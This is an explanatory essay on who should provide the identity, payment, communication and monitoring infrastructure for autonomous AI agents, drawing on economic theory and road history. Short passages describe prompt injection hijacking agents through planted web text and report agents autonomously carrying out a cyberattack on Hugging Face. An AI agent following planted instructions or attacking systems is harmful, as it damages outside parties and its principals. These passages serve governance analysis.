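# Public versus private provision of the infrastructure autonomous AI agents operate on

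## What agents rely on and what it means to provide it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions in the world, such as purchases, bookings or official filings, with limited step-by-step human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers its user, an agent deals with third parties on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. An agent needs more than a capable model to do this. An airline has to know whose agent it is selling to, money and messages have to reach the other side, and somebody has to be able to find out afterwards what happened. Agents rely on outside systems, built and run by other people, for these jobs. It is an open question whether governments, companies or bodies governed jointly by several organisations should provide them. Roads, telephone networks and the internet all raised similar questions earlier.

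Definitions of an agent differ mainly in how much human involvement they assume. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes systems that decide for themselves and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers both agents that run from start to finish with no active user and agents that carry a user's identity and intent into the task. An agent that buys or files for someone has that person as its principal, whether or not they are watching.

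Use of agents grew quickly during 2026. In July, Cloudflare, a company that routes traffic for many websites, reported that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700 per cent (cited in Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). Non-human traffic also includes search crawlers and older bots, so the first figure is a poor measure of agent use, and neither figure counts purchases. On shopping, the same paper cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG, in which 81 per cent of consumers expected to use AI and 42 per cent would let it shop entirely for them in at least one product category. Actual spending may lag well behind these intentions.

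In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols external to agents that mediate how agents interact with their surroundings, including people, institutions and each other. The definition excludes what an agent needs merely to run, such as memory and cloud computing. They compare agent infrastructure with road safety, where training changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras change the conditions for every driver, including careless ones. A developer can likewise train an agent to follow instructions, but an airline that deals with agents from fifty developers cannot inspect how each developer trained its agents.

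Chan and colleagues sort this infrastructure by function. Attribution ties actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or another party. A second group of tools shapes agents' interactions, and a third detects and remedies harmful actions. To ask who should provide the infrastructure, it is more useful to divide it by the systems organisations set up, such as payment systems and identity registers. This gives four layers: identity, payment, communication and monitoring. Identity covers attribution, while payment and communication both shape interactions. Monitoring covers the detection and remedy of harm, along with tools that let someone halt an agent's doubtful action before it takes effect, which Chan and colleagues class under interaction. The layers don't match the functions exactly. For example, reversing a fraudulent charge remedies a harm, but a bank does it within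 the payment layer.

### One booking through four layers

A traveller asks a personal agent to book a return flight for no more than $450, and the agent finds one for $400. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar holiday booking to show where current tools fall short.

Before it sells anything, the airline wants to know whom the agent acts for. The agent gives an identifier, a number or name that picks out one agent or person, but anyone can copy an identifier, so it proves nothing by itself. For proof, the airline needs a credential, a token it can check cryptographically. The traveller, or an identity service acting for the traveller, signs the token with a private key. The airline checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the contents. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity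 terms defines a credential more narrowly, as binding an identity, through an identifier, to something the holder controls, such as a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies the token still lacks that key.

In this case, the credential proves a delegation, a recorded grant of limited, revocable authority from a principal to an agent. The delegation might permit this agent to buy one return ticket for this traveller, for up to $450, before Friday. South and colleagues want the other party to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has permitted the action.

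The traveller may have withdrawn the grant an hour ago, so the airline also checks a registry, a maintained record that links an agent's identifier to its principal and to other facts about it. In the World Wide Web Consortium's draft *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023), this kind of system has a wider role, which includes providing issuers' public keys and lists of revoked credentials. A registry need not show the traveller's name to every seller. Hadfield and colleagues describe a design in which the agent presents a pseudonymous identifier, like a number plate, that a party with a grievance can ask the registry to trace to a legal person. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes forms of registry ranging from a static file on a developer's own website to distributed registries with cryptographically signed entries.

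Without the identity layer, the agent logs in with the traveller's password, a practice that has quickly become common, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity. The airline then struggles to tell the agent from the traveller, cannot limit the agent to less than the traveller's full rights, and cannot establish later which of them bought the ticket. Even good credentials are not enough when agents delegate to other agents. The personal agent might pass the search to a fare specialist, which passes the purchase to a third agent. As of April 2026, according to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard let every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the person who first granted it. Cryptography solves part of the problem. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes tokens whose permissions an agent can narrow, but never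 widen, before passing them on.

Next the agent reads the airline's offer. It can do so reliably if both sides follow a protocol, a published set of rules that lets independently built systems exchange messages. The protocol specifies where the price, baggage allowance and refund terms appear and what each field means. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes protocols that connect an agent to tools and data from protocols that connect agents to one another. The booking could use either, depending on whether the airline answers with a database or its own agent. A common protocol also reduces the number of connections developers have to write. If 50 agent developers each wrote a separate connection to each of 200 airlines, they would write 10,000 connections. With the protocol, each of the 250 parties implements it once.

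Without the communication layer, the agent has to use web pages designed for human readers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes the obstacles it meets there, including outright blocks and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites set to keep software out. The booking may fail. A worse outcome is possible if a page hides a prompt injection, text that an attacker plants so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Chan and colleagues expect interfaces built for agents to reduce this danger but not remove it, since an attacker can still put text in a message.

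The agent then needs a way to pay. A crude method is to paste a card number into its instructions and tell it to keep to the budget. South and colleagues object that the budget then depends on the model behaving as expected and resisting attack. With a payment layer, a separate service holds the card details and enforces a limit the agent cannot override, so it refuses an over-budget charge of $4,000 even if a hijacked agent requests one.

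Finer controls tie the permission to a single sale. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's payment protocol does this with a signed mandate and a hash, a short code computed from the terms of the transaction, which changes if the terms do. If the airline raised the fare from $400 to $440 after the traveller had signed for $400, the mandate would no longer match, even though $440 is still under the limit. A limit per purchase would allow ten tickets at $400 each, for a total of $4,000. *Provable Authority* therefore proposes a system that also checks each purchase against a running total and issues a permission that works only once.

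Finally, the booking leaves a record of which agent acted, under whose authority, on what offer and at what price. Booth and colleagues treat such logging as a separate need from identification and authorisation, and ask how to make logs tamper-proof and how to link each action to a human approval. If the agent books the wrong month, the traveller can point to the terms of the delegation, and the airline or card issuer can work out who bears the loss and perhaps void the ticket. Without a monitoring layer, the two sides have only their own accounts of what happened, and nobody can notice that the same fault has affected a thousand other travellers. Chan and colleagues add that a company deploying an agent does not see how its output affects other people's agents, and that no intermediary monitors agents that people run on home computers. Reports from businesses that deal with such agents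 could provide the missing information.

Having the traveller approve every step instead of all this could undermine accountability. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests click "allow" by reflex, which destroys the accountability that approval was supposed to create. Chan and colleagues point out that easy reversal also gives users and developers less reason to be careful if somebody else will undo the mistakes and absorb the expense.

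The layers depend on one another. A log cannot be used to identify who acted unless it includes a reliable identifier, and a payment service cannot enforce a limit unless a delegation records it. The layers also differ in how many parties must join before they become useful. A messaging protocol is useless to the first airline that adopts it until some agents use it too, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's errors helps its owner immediately.

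### Six acts of provision

"Providing" one of these systems can mean several things. *The Organization of Local Public Economies* (1987), a study of local government by the US Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, distinguishes provision, which is deciding what services a community will have, to what standard and at whose expense, from production, which is delivering them. A town that decides on trash collection twice a week has made a provision decision, and it can then run its own trucks or hire a firm. The study treats governance, the rules that determine who gets to make such choices, as a third matter.

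Infrastructure contracts divide the work more finely. The World Bank's *PPP Reference Guide Version 3* (2021), a manual on public-private partnerships, explains that some contract types are named for the functions they transfer to the company. A design-build-finance-operate-maintain contract transfers all five functions. Other names, such as build-own-operate-transfer, reflect who legally owns and controls the asset.

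These lists cover what a government can hand to a contractor. Agent infrastructure often starts in private hands, so the powers that a government might take up matter just as much, and six acts are worth keeping apart:

- **Funding** is bearing the cost, whether through taxes, fees or a company's own capital.
- **Building** is designing the system and writing the software.
- **Owning** is holding the legal rights in it, including the right to sell it or shut it down.
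- **Operating** is keeping it running from day to day. The operator usually sees the data that pass through, so operating a registry of agents brings knowledge of who is dealing with whom.
- **Setting rules** is deciding who may join, what they pay, what they must prove and on what grounds they lose access.
- **Requiring use** is denying people the choice to stay outside.

### Public, private and consortium provision

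Under public provision, a state body owns or runs the system, or pays for it and sets its terms. Under private provision, a company owns and runs the system and sets its terms, within general law. Under consortium provision, several organisations jointly govern a system or a standard through a shared body. Neither who builds a system nor whether the law requires its use determines the type of provision. A government that buys its software from a contractor, for example, still provides the service. Real arrangements combine owning, running, paying and setting terms in different ways, so some fit these definitions better than others.

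| Arrangement | What the state does | What companies do | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility that a private firm operates for a public owner | Owns and finances | Operate and maintain, for a share of customers' payments | Public |
| Credit cards with a legal right to dispute charges | Sets some of the rules | Everything else | Private |
| Trading halts on a privately owned stock exchange | Standardises the rules | Own and operate | Private, under public rules |
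| Compulsory agent register whose operator sets fees and entry conditions | Requires use | Everything else | Private |
| Compulsory agent register with fees and entry conditions in statute | Requires use and sets the rules | Fund, build, own and operate | Private, under public rules |
| Message format that developers agree through a shared body | Nothing, or takes part as a member | Fund, build and jointly set the rules | Consortium |

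The utility follows a contract type called affermage. The *Topic Guide Public Private Partnerships* describes a version in which the operating firm has no duty to finance the system and gives part of its receipts to the public agency that owns the assets. The agency's ownership is enough to make this public provision, even though customers may deal only with the firm.

A compulsory register is the hardest case to classify. A statute might bar agents from opening a bank account unless they appear in a register that a single company runs. If the company sets its own fees and conditions, this is private provision, though an uncomfortable form of it, because the law has taken away the customers' ability to leave. If the statute fixes the fees, the conditions of entry and the grounds for revealing a principal's name, the case falls between the definitions, because the state does not own, run or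 pay for the register, but the company does not set its terms. "Private provision under public rules" is the most accurate label, since the company still holds the data, employs the people who can see them and can go bankrupt. If the state also starts paying the company, the register becomes public provision, just as trash collection is public when a town hires a firm to do it.

Consortium provision also has borderline cases. If a company writes a protocol, hands it to a shared body and keeps enough votes to block any change, control of the rules remains private even though the body is nominally shared. Control is shared only if the other members can change the rules over the largest member's objection.

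Different parties can also provide different parts of a single layer. *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a separate essay in which Chan expects companies to build most of these systems unprompted, gives the example of a business whose agent shows an official ID to a supplier. A contractor can write the protocol for presenting the ID, but the government has to supply the means of checking it, such as a public key. The flight booking could likewise use a public identity check, a private card network and a consortium's message format, so the three labels apply to each component separately.

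## When markets provide shared infrastructure and when they do not

A company builds shared infrastructure when it expects to collect enough of the benefit to cover the cost. Economists use several concepts to predict when that will happen, and these apply differently to different parts of agent infrastructure.

A public good has two properties: one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and the supplier cannot exclude people who do not pay. A flood barrier protects every house behind it, even if the owner refused to contribute, so few owners would subscribe to a company's flood protection. A club good, such as a subscription television channel, shares the first property, but its supplier can exclude non-payers. Markets supply club goods fairly well, although a supplier may turn away people it could serve at almost no cost.

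A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose a registry costs $20 million a year to run, plus $1 for each agent on it. One registry with 10 million agents costs $30 million, or $3 per agent. If two registries split the same agents equally, each costs $25 million, or $5 per agent.

A network effect concerns value instead of cost: a network becomes more valuable to its participants as more people join. Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, give WhatsApp as an example. A registry of 10 million agents is worth more to a bank than a registry of 10,000, because the bank is more likely to find the agent that has just asked to open an account. Both concepts favour large providers, but the remedies differ. Competing registries could share a network effect if their systems were interoperable, just as telephone companies connect each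 other's calls, but interoperability would not remove the cost of the second $20 million.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If a developer sells a careless agent and the agent damages a stranger's website, the developer and the customer can ignore the damage when they agree on a price, unless the law makes one of them pay for it.

The identity layer is mostly a club good with network effects. A registry can charge agents to join and sellers to look them up, so a company can earn money from running one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that the advantage of size could be durable here. It argues that content or listings that software can simulate give a platform little protection from competitors, whereas a large body of authenticated records makes trust easier to establish and so attracts more users. Payment has a similar structure.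 Buyers want a method that sellers accept, sellers accept the methods that buyers use, and the operator can take a fee from each transaction.

In the communication layer, a published protocol is close to a pure public good because any developer can implement it without using it up. Companies write protocols and give them away, even though simple theory would predict that too few get written. They earn their return by selling agents, and an agent that can deal with 200 airlines sells better than one that can deal with two.

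A shop will pay for a monitoring tool that warns it when its own agent has misread an order, because the shop benefits. But a system that detects the same fault across thousands of companies also protects people who paid nothing, so a market is likely to supply too little of it.

### Chan's case for private provision

Chan makes the most direct argument for leaving most of this work to companies. The essay, published by the research centre GovAI and dated 1 July 2025, predates most of the systems and incidents now relevant to its argument.

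The argument's premises are that companies build what makes their own products more valuable and that tools for user control and interaction do this. People prefer agents they can control, so developers have a reason to offer spending limits, undo functions and previews of what an agent is about to do. Agents are also worth more if they can deal with websites and each other. Websites have their own motive because they want to keep out spam without losing sales to customers who send agents.

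Chan expects weaker incentives for managing systemic risk. In his example, several businesses use the same AI company's agent to manage their inventory, and an attacker hijacks all of their agents by planting a single prompt injection on a supplier's website. Few customers choose an agent for its effect on everyone else's safety, and competitors may be reluctant to share the information that would reveal such an attack. He cites two precedents for a larger public role, financial regulators' monitoring bodies and trading halts, both of which governments set up or standardised after crashes.

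He then asks whether privately built systems would be secure, neutral and interoperable. He is fairly optimistic about security, because large technology companies stake their reputations on it and private actors championed the encryption of web traffic. He sees motives for private providers to favour some agents over others and to lock users in, but in mid-2025 he had no evidence that either was happening.

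He thinks only one gap, the checking of official IDs, clearly requires government action, and opening access to it costs little where digital IDs already exist. For the other gaps, he recommends that governments monitor the market without intervening for now. For example, consumer protection agencies could test new agents and infrastructure, and statistical agencies could track adoption. If they found that private systems were failing, governments could bring companies together to agree on standards, regulate the companies, or set up institutions to provide the infrastructure.

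Chan acknowledges that his analysis assumes companies respond more or less rationally to incentives, although inertia at a large platform could delay useful infrastructure. He also notes that government intervention might fail where markets do, because agencies lack technical skill, users fear surveillance or censorship, or lobbyists weaken the result. The analysis also leaves out places with little digital access, where people may struggle to use agents at all.

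### Why a firm declines monitoring worth three times its cost

The premise about systemic risk is an argument about externalities. A hypothetical firm could spend $10 million on a monitoring system that would avert $30 million of expected losses, of which $6 million would fall on the firm and $24 million on other people. Society would gain $20 million from the purchase, but the firm would lose $4 million, so it would not buy the system even if its managers were competent and well informed.

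Governments can change this calculation in several ways.

| Policy | Cost to the firm ($m) | Loss the firm avoids ($m) | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | No |
| Liability for all outside losses | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| Liability, with victims recovering a tenth of their losses | 10 | 8.4 | No |
| Subsidy of $5m | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Mandate, with an expected penalty of $5m for ignoring it | 10 | 11 | Yes |
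| Public supply | 0 | 6 | No need: the state supplies it |

Liability makes the firm pay for harm to others. Shifting just over $4 million of the outside losses to the firm, or one-sixth, is enough to make it buy. But victims must be able to find the responsible party and win a claim. If they recover only a tenth of their losses, liability adds just $2.4 million, and the firm still does not buy. A good identity layer makes liability more effective by helping victims find who is responsible. As of April 2026, according to *AI Identity*, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and the EU's AI Act did not assign responsibility when a delegated agent exceeded its mandate. Hadfield and colleagues argue that existing tort, property and company law can already hold people responsible for what agents do, but that helps only if victims can trace the agent and the defendant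 can pay. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a registry whose top tier requires a surety bond, which is money pledged in advance against claims. He expects the registry's records to make insurance possible without a government mandate.

A subsidy of a little over $4 million would also be enough. But only the firm knows that it would save itself $6 million, and it has an incentive to report a smaller figure and ask for a larger subsidy. Some firms would also collect the subsidy for monitoring they had already planned to buy.

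A mandate spares taxpayers the cost but encourages firms to comply as cheaply as possible. The firm might buy a $3 million product that satisfies the wording of the rule but prevents only $5 million of losses. A uniform mandate would also force a small firm to buy the full $10 million system even if its agents could cause at most $2 million of harm.

Under public supply, the state pays for the system and does not have to persuade the firm to care about strangers. The system would be worth having even at $15 million. However, the state would need the firm's logs, and without good access to them, its system might catch far less than the firm's own would.

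Companies sometimes solve the problem among themselves. Suppose the $24 million of outside losses falls on four other firms, $6 million each. If all five firms split the bill, each pays $2 million for a net gain of $4 million. But any one of them would gain more by staying out while the others paid. A consortium can hold together if it withholds its warnings from non-members, which turns the public good into a club good. Chan notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among leading AI companies. This works less well when the losses fall on the general public, who are not members of the consortium.

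### How the argument fared in 2026

The prediction that companies would build tools for interaction has held up well. x402, a protocol launched in May 2025, lets agents pay for online services within an ordinary web exchange. *Governance by Design* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Google, Visa, Circle, AWS and Stripe among its backers. In its first nine months, x402 processed more than 150 million transactions worth about $50 million, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026). The average transaction was roughly 33 cents, so the volume shows that agents can pay for data and computing but is little evidence of whether people will trust them to buy a $400 flight. ERC-8004, a set of blockchain registries for agents' identities and reputations, went live in January 2026.

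Both papers find that these systems lack governance. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* offers its own product as the remedy, but the finding fits Chan's reasoning. Companies first built the infrastructure that lets agents transact and were slower to build the infrastructure that lets outsiders hold them to account.

His premise about user control has weaker support. x402 is designed to let agents pay without human approval. In an earlier paper, Chan and colleagues were themselves unsure that the market would supply enough tools for user oversight. *How will your AI agent talk to my AI agent*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, highlights this doubt. Developers may hesitate to let customers restrict an agent if the restrictions cost the developer money.

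Events have largely confirmed the premise about systemic risk. Hadfield and colleagues describe a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced the agents, but the next attacker might not be traceable. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about the reporting duty may be part of the reason. These incidents show harm to outsiders and a developer disclosing less than those outsiders would want, though none involved the case Chan had in mind, a fault spreading through many companies at once.

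A government that relies on companies' reports cannot monitor what they leave out, which weakens the advice to monitor and hold back. The concern about neutrality also looks less hypothetical than it did in mid-2025. Boulos (2025) complains in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* that platforms block agents arbitrarily.

The United States has so far done roughly what Chan suggested. TinyFish's *The Scaffolding Nobody Voted On* reports that NIST launched a programme on agent standards in February 2026. NIST also invited comments on identity and authorisation. But Forkast reports that NIST is unlikely to publish final agent-specific guidance before 2027.

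Whether that delay matters depends on how hard it would be to reverse a bad outcome. A government can safely wait for evidence of failure if users can switch easily, but if network effects lock them in, the failure will be hard to fix by the time the evidence appears. Agranat and Gal argue that the time for effective intervention in the market for agents is already running out. Chan's essay leaves to future work the question of what evidence would justify moving from monitoring to action.

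### The case for public ownership

Several organisations have argued parts of the opposite case, for state ownership of the identity registry. The state has good reason to own it if the identity layer is essential and tends towards a single provider, and if contracts and rules cannot fully constrain a private owner.

CEPS's *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), a commentary from a European think tank, supports the first premise. Laws can define what agents may do, but they cannot be applied reliably unless actions can be linked to agents. CEPS concludes that Europe must design and deploy an identity system for agents. Fayad (2026) called for treating agent identity as digital public infrastructure at a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Digital Public Infrastructure Act Should Be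 America's Next Public Works Project* compares public systems for identity, payments and data exchange to roads and bridges. Registration also raises a fairness problem, because if every bank requires a registered agent, a person whom the registry refuses cannot go to another bank.

The registry that costs $3 per agent with one operator and $5 with two already supports the second premise, and network effects strengthen the case. Agranat and Gal explain how the market for agents could become concentrated through preferential attachment. An agent that buys for many people can bargain for better prices, so new users choose it and users of other agents switch to it. A registry has no comparable bargaining power over prices, but a company with the dominant agent could require everyone who wants to reach its users to adopt its registry.

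Competition law offers limited help. Agranat and Gal give the example of an agent that represents 25 per cent of shoppers at the American retailer Target. This share is well below the usual threshold for abuse of dominance, yet Target might give in to the agent's demands because it cannot afford to lose those sales. Even a proven monopoly may be lawful if its owner has done nothing to exclude rivals.

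The third premise has a more general basis in economic theory, which explains why even a carefully written contract may fail.

### What a private owner has reason to cut

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. They assume that a contract can specify a basic service but cannot anticipate every situation. Whoever owns the facility decides what happens in situations the contract does not cover, a power economists call residual control.

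In the model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The benefit to society, B, and the cost of running the service, C, are:

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ describe the basic service. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but damages quality by b(e), and β(i) is the value of quality improvements after their costs. The government and the manager can both see the damage, but neither can prove it to a court, so the contract cannot forbid it. Effort itself also has a cost, *e* + *i*. The best outcome for society maximises

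c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i,

which means cutting costs until the last dollar of effort saves one dollar after subtracting the damage to quality: c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. For improvements, the condition is β′(i) = 1.

A private owner can cut costs without permission and keeps the savings. To profit from a quality improvement, the owner has to negotiate with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The owner therefore maximises

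c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.

The owner does not count the damage b(e), so it cuts costs too far, until c′(e) = 1. It also invests too little in quality, stopping when ½β′(i) = 1.

A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, so the damage counts. But the manager receives only part of the gain, and maximises

(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gains that the government could not obtain without this manager. At λ = 1, the manager is irreplaceable and has the same incentive to improve quality as a private owner. The lower λ is, the less reason the manager has to do anything new. Costs are therefore always lower under private ownership, while quality may be higher or lower.

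A registry of agents fits this model in part. A contract can require it to answer queries within 200 milliseconds and to be online 99.9 per cent of the time. It is much harder to specify how carefully staff should check that a principal exists, how fairly they should treat an agent's owner who disputes a suspension, or how hard they should look for copied agents. Hadfield and colleagues note that agents, unlike people, can split, merge and be cloned, so new problems will keep appearing after the contract is signed. The registry's owner could replace the staff who review suspicious registrations with a cheaper automatic check. The registry would answer queries just as fast, and the damage would appear only when a fraudster's agent passed the check.

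A hypothetical example shows how either public or private provision can be the better choice. Suppose, in millions of dollars, that cost-cutting saves c(e) = 4√e, that each dollar saved lowers the value of quality by 75 cents, and that improvements are worth β(i) = 4√i.

| Registry ($m) | Costs saved | Quality lost | Quality gained | Effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 2.00 | 1.50 | 8.00 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
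| Private owner | 8.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Public owner, λ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.00 | 1.06 | 3.19 |
| Public owner, λ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

The private owner spends $4 million of effort to save $8 million, which is worthwhile for the owner, but users lose $6 million of quality. An irreplaceable public manager does much better for society. A public manager with λ = 0.2 does slightly worse than the private owner, because almost nothing improves. The ranking also depends on how much the cuts damage quality. If each dollar saved reduced quality by only 10 cents, the private owner would beat even the irreplaceable public manager, by $6.2 million to $5.4 million.

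Hart and colleagues apply the model to prisons, where private operators were about 10 per cent cheaper, mainly because they paid guards less. Over fifteen months in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. Hart and colleagues treat this comparison as only suggestive, because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. They favour private firms for rubbish collection, because poor quality does little harm, and for weapons, because a buyer can test whether a weapon meets its specification and innovation matters a great deal.

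The quality of a registry is hard to measure, which favours public ownership, but a registry needs constant innovation, which favours private ownership if public employees have weak incentives. Hart and colleagues distinguish routine services, where contracts can be nearly complete, from services such as foreign policy, where most of the work is responding to unforeseen events. Answering queries about an agent's status is routine, but deciding when to reveal a principal's name or whether to suspend 100,000 agents during an attack is not. A private owner could charge heavily for any change to the agreed procedure for such decisions. The theory therefore supports public control over these decisions more strongly than public ownership of the servers.

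### Replies to the case for public ownership

Competition can remove the central problem in the model. If customers can judge quality and choose among many suppliers, a supplier that damages quality loses money, and private supply gives the best result. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, expects several registries of agents, including ones from the credit bureau Experian, the payments company Nuvei and the card networks. That would count against the premise of a single provider, at least in the early years. Guggenberger (2025) argues in *The Platform-Property Paradox* that platforms become dominant mainly because of how the law designs property rights, and that technology does not make their dominance inevitable. If so, legislators could limit a platform owner's power to exclude others without the state having to buy the platform.

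The customers who choose a registry may not be the people who depend on its quality. Hart and colleagues argue against letting prisoners choose their prison, because operators would attract them with drugs and easy escapes. The owner of a dubious agent would likewise look for the registry with the weakest checks. Competition works better if banks and sellers choose which registries to accept, since they lose money when a bad agent gets through.

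A government may not be able to run the layer well, even though the layer is essential. NIST's slow timetable is one reason for doubt. A government that lacks engineers can hire a contractor, but the contract will again be incomplete, and the government may not enforce even the clear parts. Hart and colleagues describe a detention centre in New Jersey where the operator failed to train guards as its contract required. The immigration service did too little about it, and a riot followed. They also note that paying for a service does not guarantee that a government has good motives. Corrupt politicians tend to privatise too much, because a firm will pay a larger bribe for a secure contract than a manager will for a job the government can take away. Politicians who reward public employees for their votes tend to privatise too little.

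Fear of surveillance is another obstacle. People may trust a government less than a company with a registry's records, since the government can also arrest them. Private ownership only partly solves this, because companies misuse data and authorities can demand it from them. Wilkinson (2025), who wants a federal strategy for digital identity in the United States, asks for safeguards against abuse by both governments and companies. As one safeguard, Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party hold the link between an agent's pseudonym and its principal, and disclose it only through due process of law when the agent has caused harm. This could work under public or private ownership, and they think it could begin without new legislation or a new government body. Hadfield (2026) gives the law a larger role in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, which includes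 registration and identification regimes for agents among the legal infrastructure that governments should create. Registration could be voluntary at first, but principals who plan to cause harm would have no reason to register.

Hart and colleagues observe that any regulatory policy is itself an incomplete contract. Under the model, this weakens the argument, available to defenders of private supply, that regulating owners is enough. A regulator can measure a registry's response time more easily than its fairness. However, a regulator can change the rules during the relationship, which most contractors' customers cannot do. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, warns that detailed rules for one sector age quickly when technology changes. It prefers the open-ended standards of competition law but concedes that competition law can be slow. That delay may make competition law useless against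 a registry that harms people within hours.

Some proposals try to keep private owners in check without replacing them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Who Controls Whether Your AI Agents Can Be Found* recommends requiring platforms to support at least one open standard for finding agents, and publicly funding open-source tools. Both would make it easier to leave a bad provider. The state could also offer a public option, a service it runs alongside private ones. The blog DemocracySpot proposes one for agents that help people apply for government services, and argues that it should exist from the start. It cites Direct File, a free tax-filing service that the US tax authority launched in 2024 after years of resistance from tax preparation firms. A public registry could face the same resistance if companies had already built a profitable business in checking agents' identities.

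## Lessons from roads and telephone networks

The United States has left roads to private companies, built them with taxes and leased them to investors. It let one company run most of its telephone network, later broke that company up, and now requires carriers to sign calls cryptographically. This history is evidence of how owners, regulators and industry bodies behaved over decades. Some of its lessons do not transfer to agents, because software, unlike a road or a copper wire, costs almost nothing to copy, works at any distance and can change within weeks.

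### Turnpikes that rarely paid

Around 1800, New York's towns maintained their roads with compulsory labour. Eligible men owed at least three days' work on average, or could pay 62.5 cents a day instead. *Economy, Community, and Law* (Klein and Majewski, 1992) explains that farmers did the repairs when their crops allowed, and that nobody could plan for a whole route. The state therefore chartered companies to build turnpikes, where travellers paid tolls at gates. At least 2,000 private companies operated American toll roads during the 19th century, according to *Private Toll Roads* (Klein and Fielding, 1991).

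A turnpike cost about $1,500 a mile, so a 20-mile road cost $30,000 at a time when a labourer earned a dollar a day. Landowners, merchants and farmers bought shares mainly for better transport and higher land values, and few expected good dividends. Henry Clay told Congress in 1817 that investors in a turnpike might earn less than 3 per cent a year while society gained 15 or 20 per cent. Landowners benefited from a road whether or not they had paid for it, so organisers went door to door and relied on social pressure to raise the money. As many as 65 per cent of New York's chartered companies failed. In Connecticut, only 20 of 100 operating turnpikes made profits of 3 to 10 per cent for ten years or longer, according to *Early Turnpikes Provided Solution to Lack of Reliable Roads*.

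Many turnpikes ran over old public roads, and local people objected to paying for a route they had used freely. New York's legislature exempted from tolls anyone who lived within a mile of a gate and anyone travelling to church, a funeral, a mill, a doctor or a polling place. Klein and Majewski think the exemptions were too generous. The companies lost income, and the roads deteriorated. The exemptions protected people who had no other route, but at the companies' expense. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia, most turnpikes had returned to public use by the end of the century, as charters expired or companies gave up unprofitable roads. The states gained a road network after investors had borne the losses.

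AI companies that give away protocols to sell agents are in a similar position to the turnpike investors, and they may stop maintaining the protocols if the agents stop selling. Similar exemptions could also weaken registries of agents. If a law made a registry serve small traders for free and did not replace the lost income, the owner would have a reason to spend less on checking who those traders were.

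### Motorways paid for by taxpayers

The Interstate Highway System is the main American example of public provision. Under a 1956 law, the federal government paid 90 per cent of the construction cost, mostly from a tax on fuel, so drivers still paid for the roads. The states built and owned them. The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *turnpike* (2025) describes the tollgate and the later gasoline tax as two ways to make traffic pay for the road. Because no stretch had to earn a profit, the network could cross thinly populated states, and most of it had no tolls.

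Taxpayers bore the considerable risk of higher costs. Congress authorised about $25 billion over 13 years, but construction took more than 35 years and the final official cost estimate, in 1991, was about $129 billion. Inflation accounted for part of the increase. Public ownership also did not make planners take every external cost into account. They routed motorways through city neighbourhoods and displaced hundreds of thousands of people.

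Maintenance was a persistent weakness. The original programme paid for construction and left upkeep to the states, and Congress did not add money for resurfacing until 1976. Congress left the fuel tax at 18.4 cents a gallon for three decades after 1993, and from 2008 it had to top up the highway fund from general revenue. Politicians get more credit for opening a road than for repairing one. Those funding a public identity system for agents would also be tempted to neglect maintenance, and they would have less time to correct the problem, because an attacker can exploit an unpatched registry the day after someone discovers the flaw, while a road surface takes years to wear out.

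### The lease of the Indiana Toll Road

A concession is a long contract under which a company runs a public asset and collects the revenue. In 2006, Indiana leased its 157-mile toll road to a Spanish-Australian consortium under a 75-year concession for $3.8 billion. The Reason Foundation's *Leasing the Indiana Toll Road*, which favours such leases, argues that public management had served the road badly. The state had not raised tolls in 20 years, the road was losing money, and maintenance had fallen behind.

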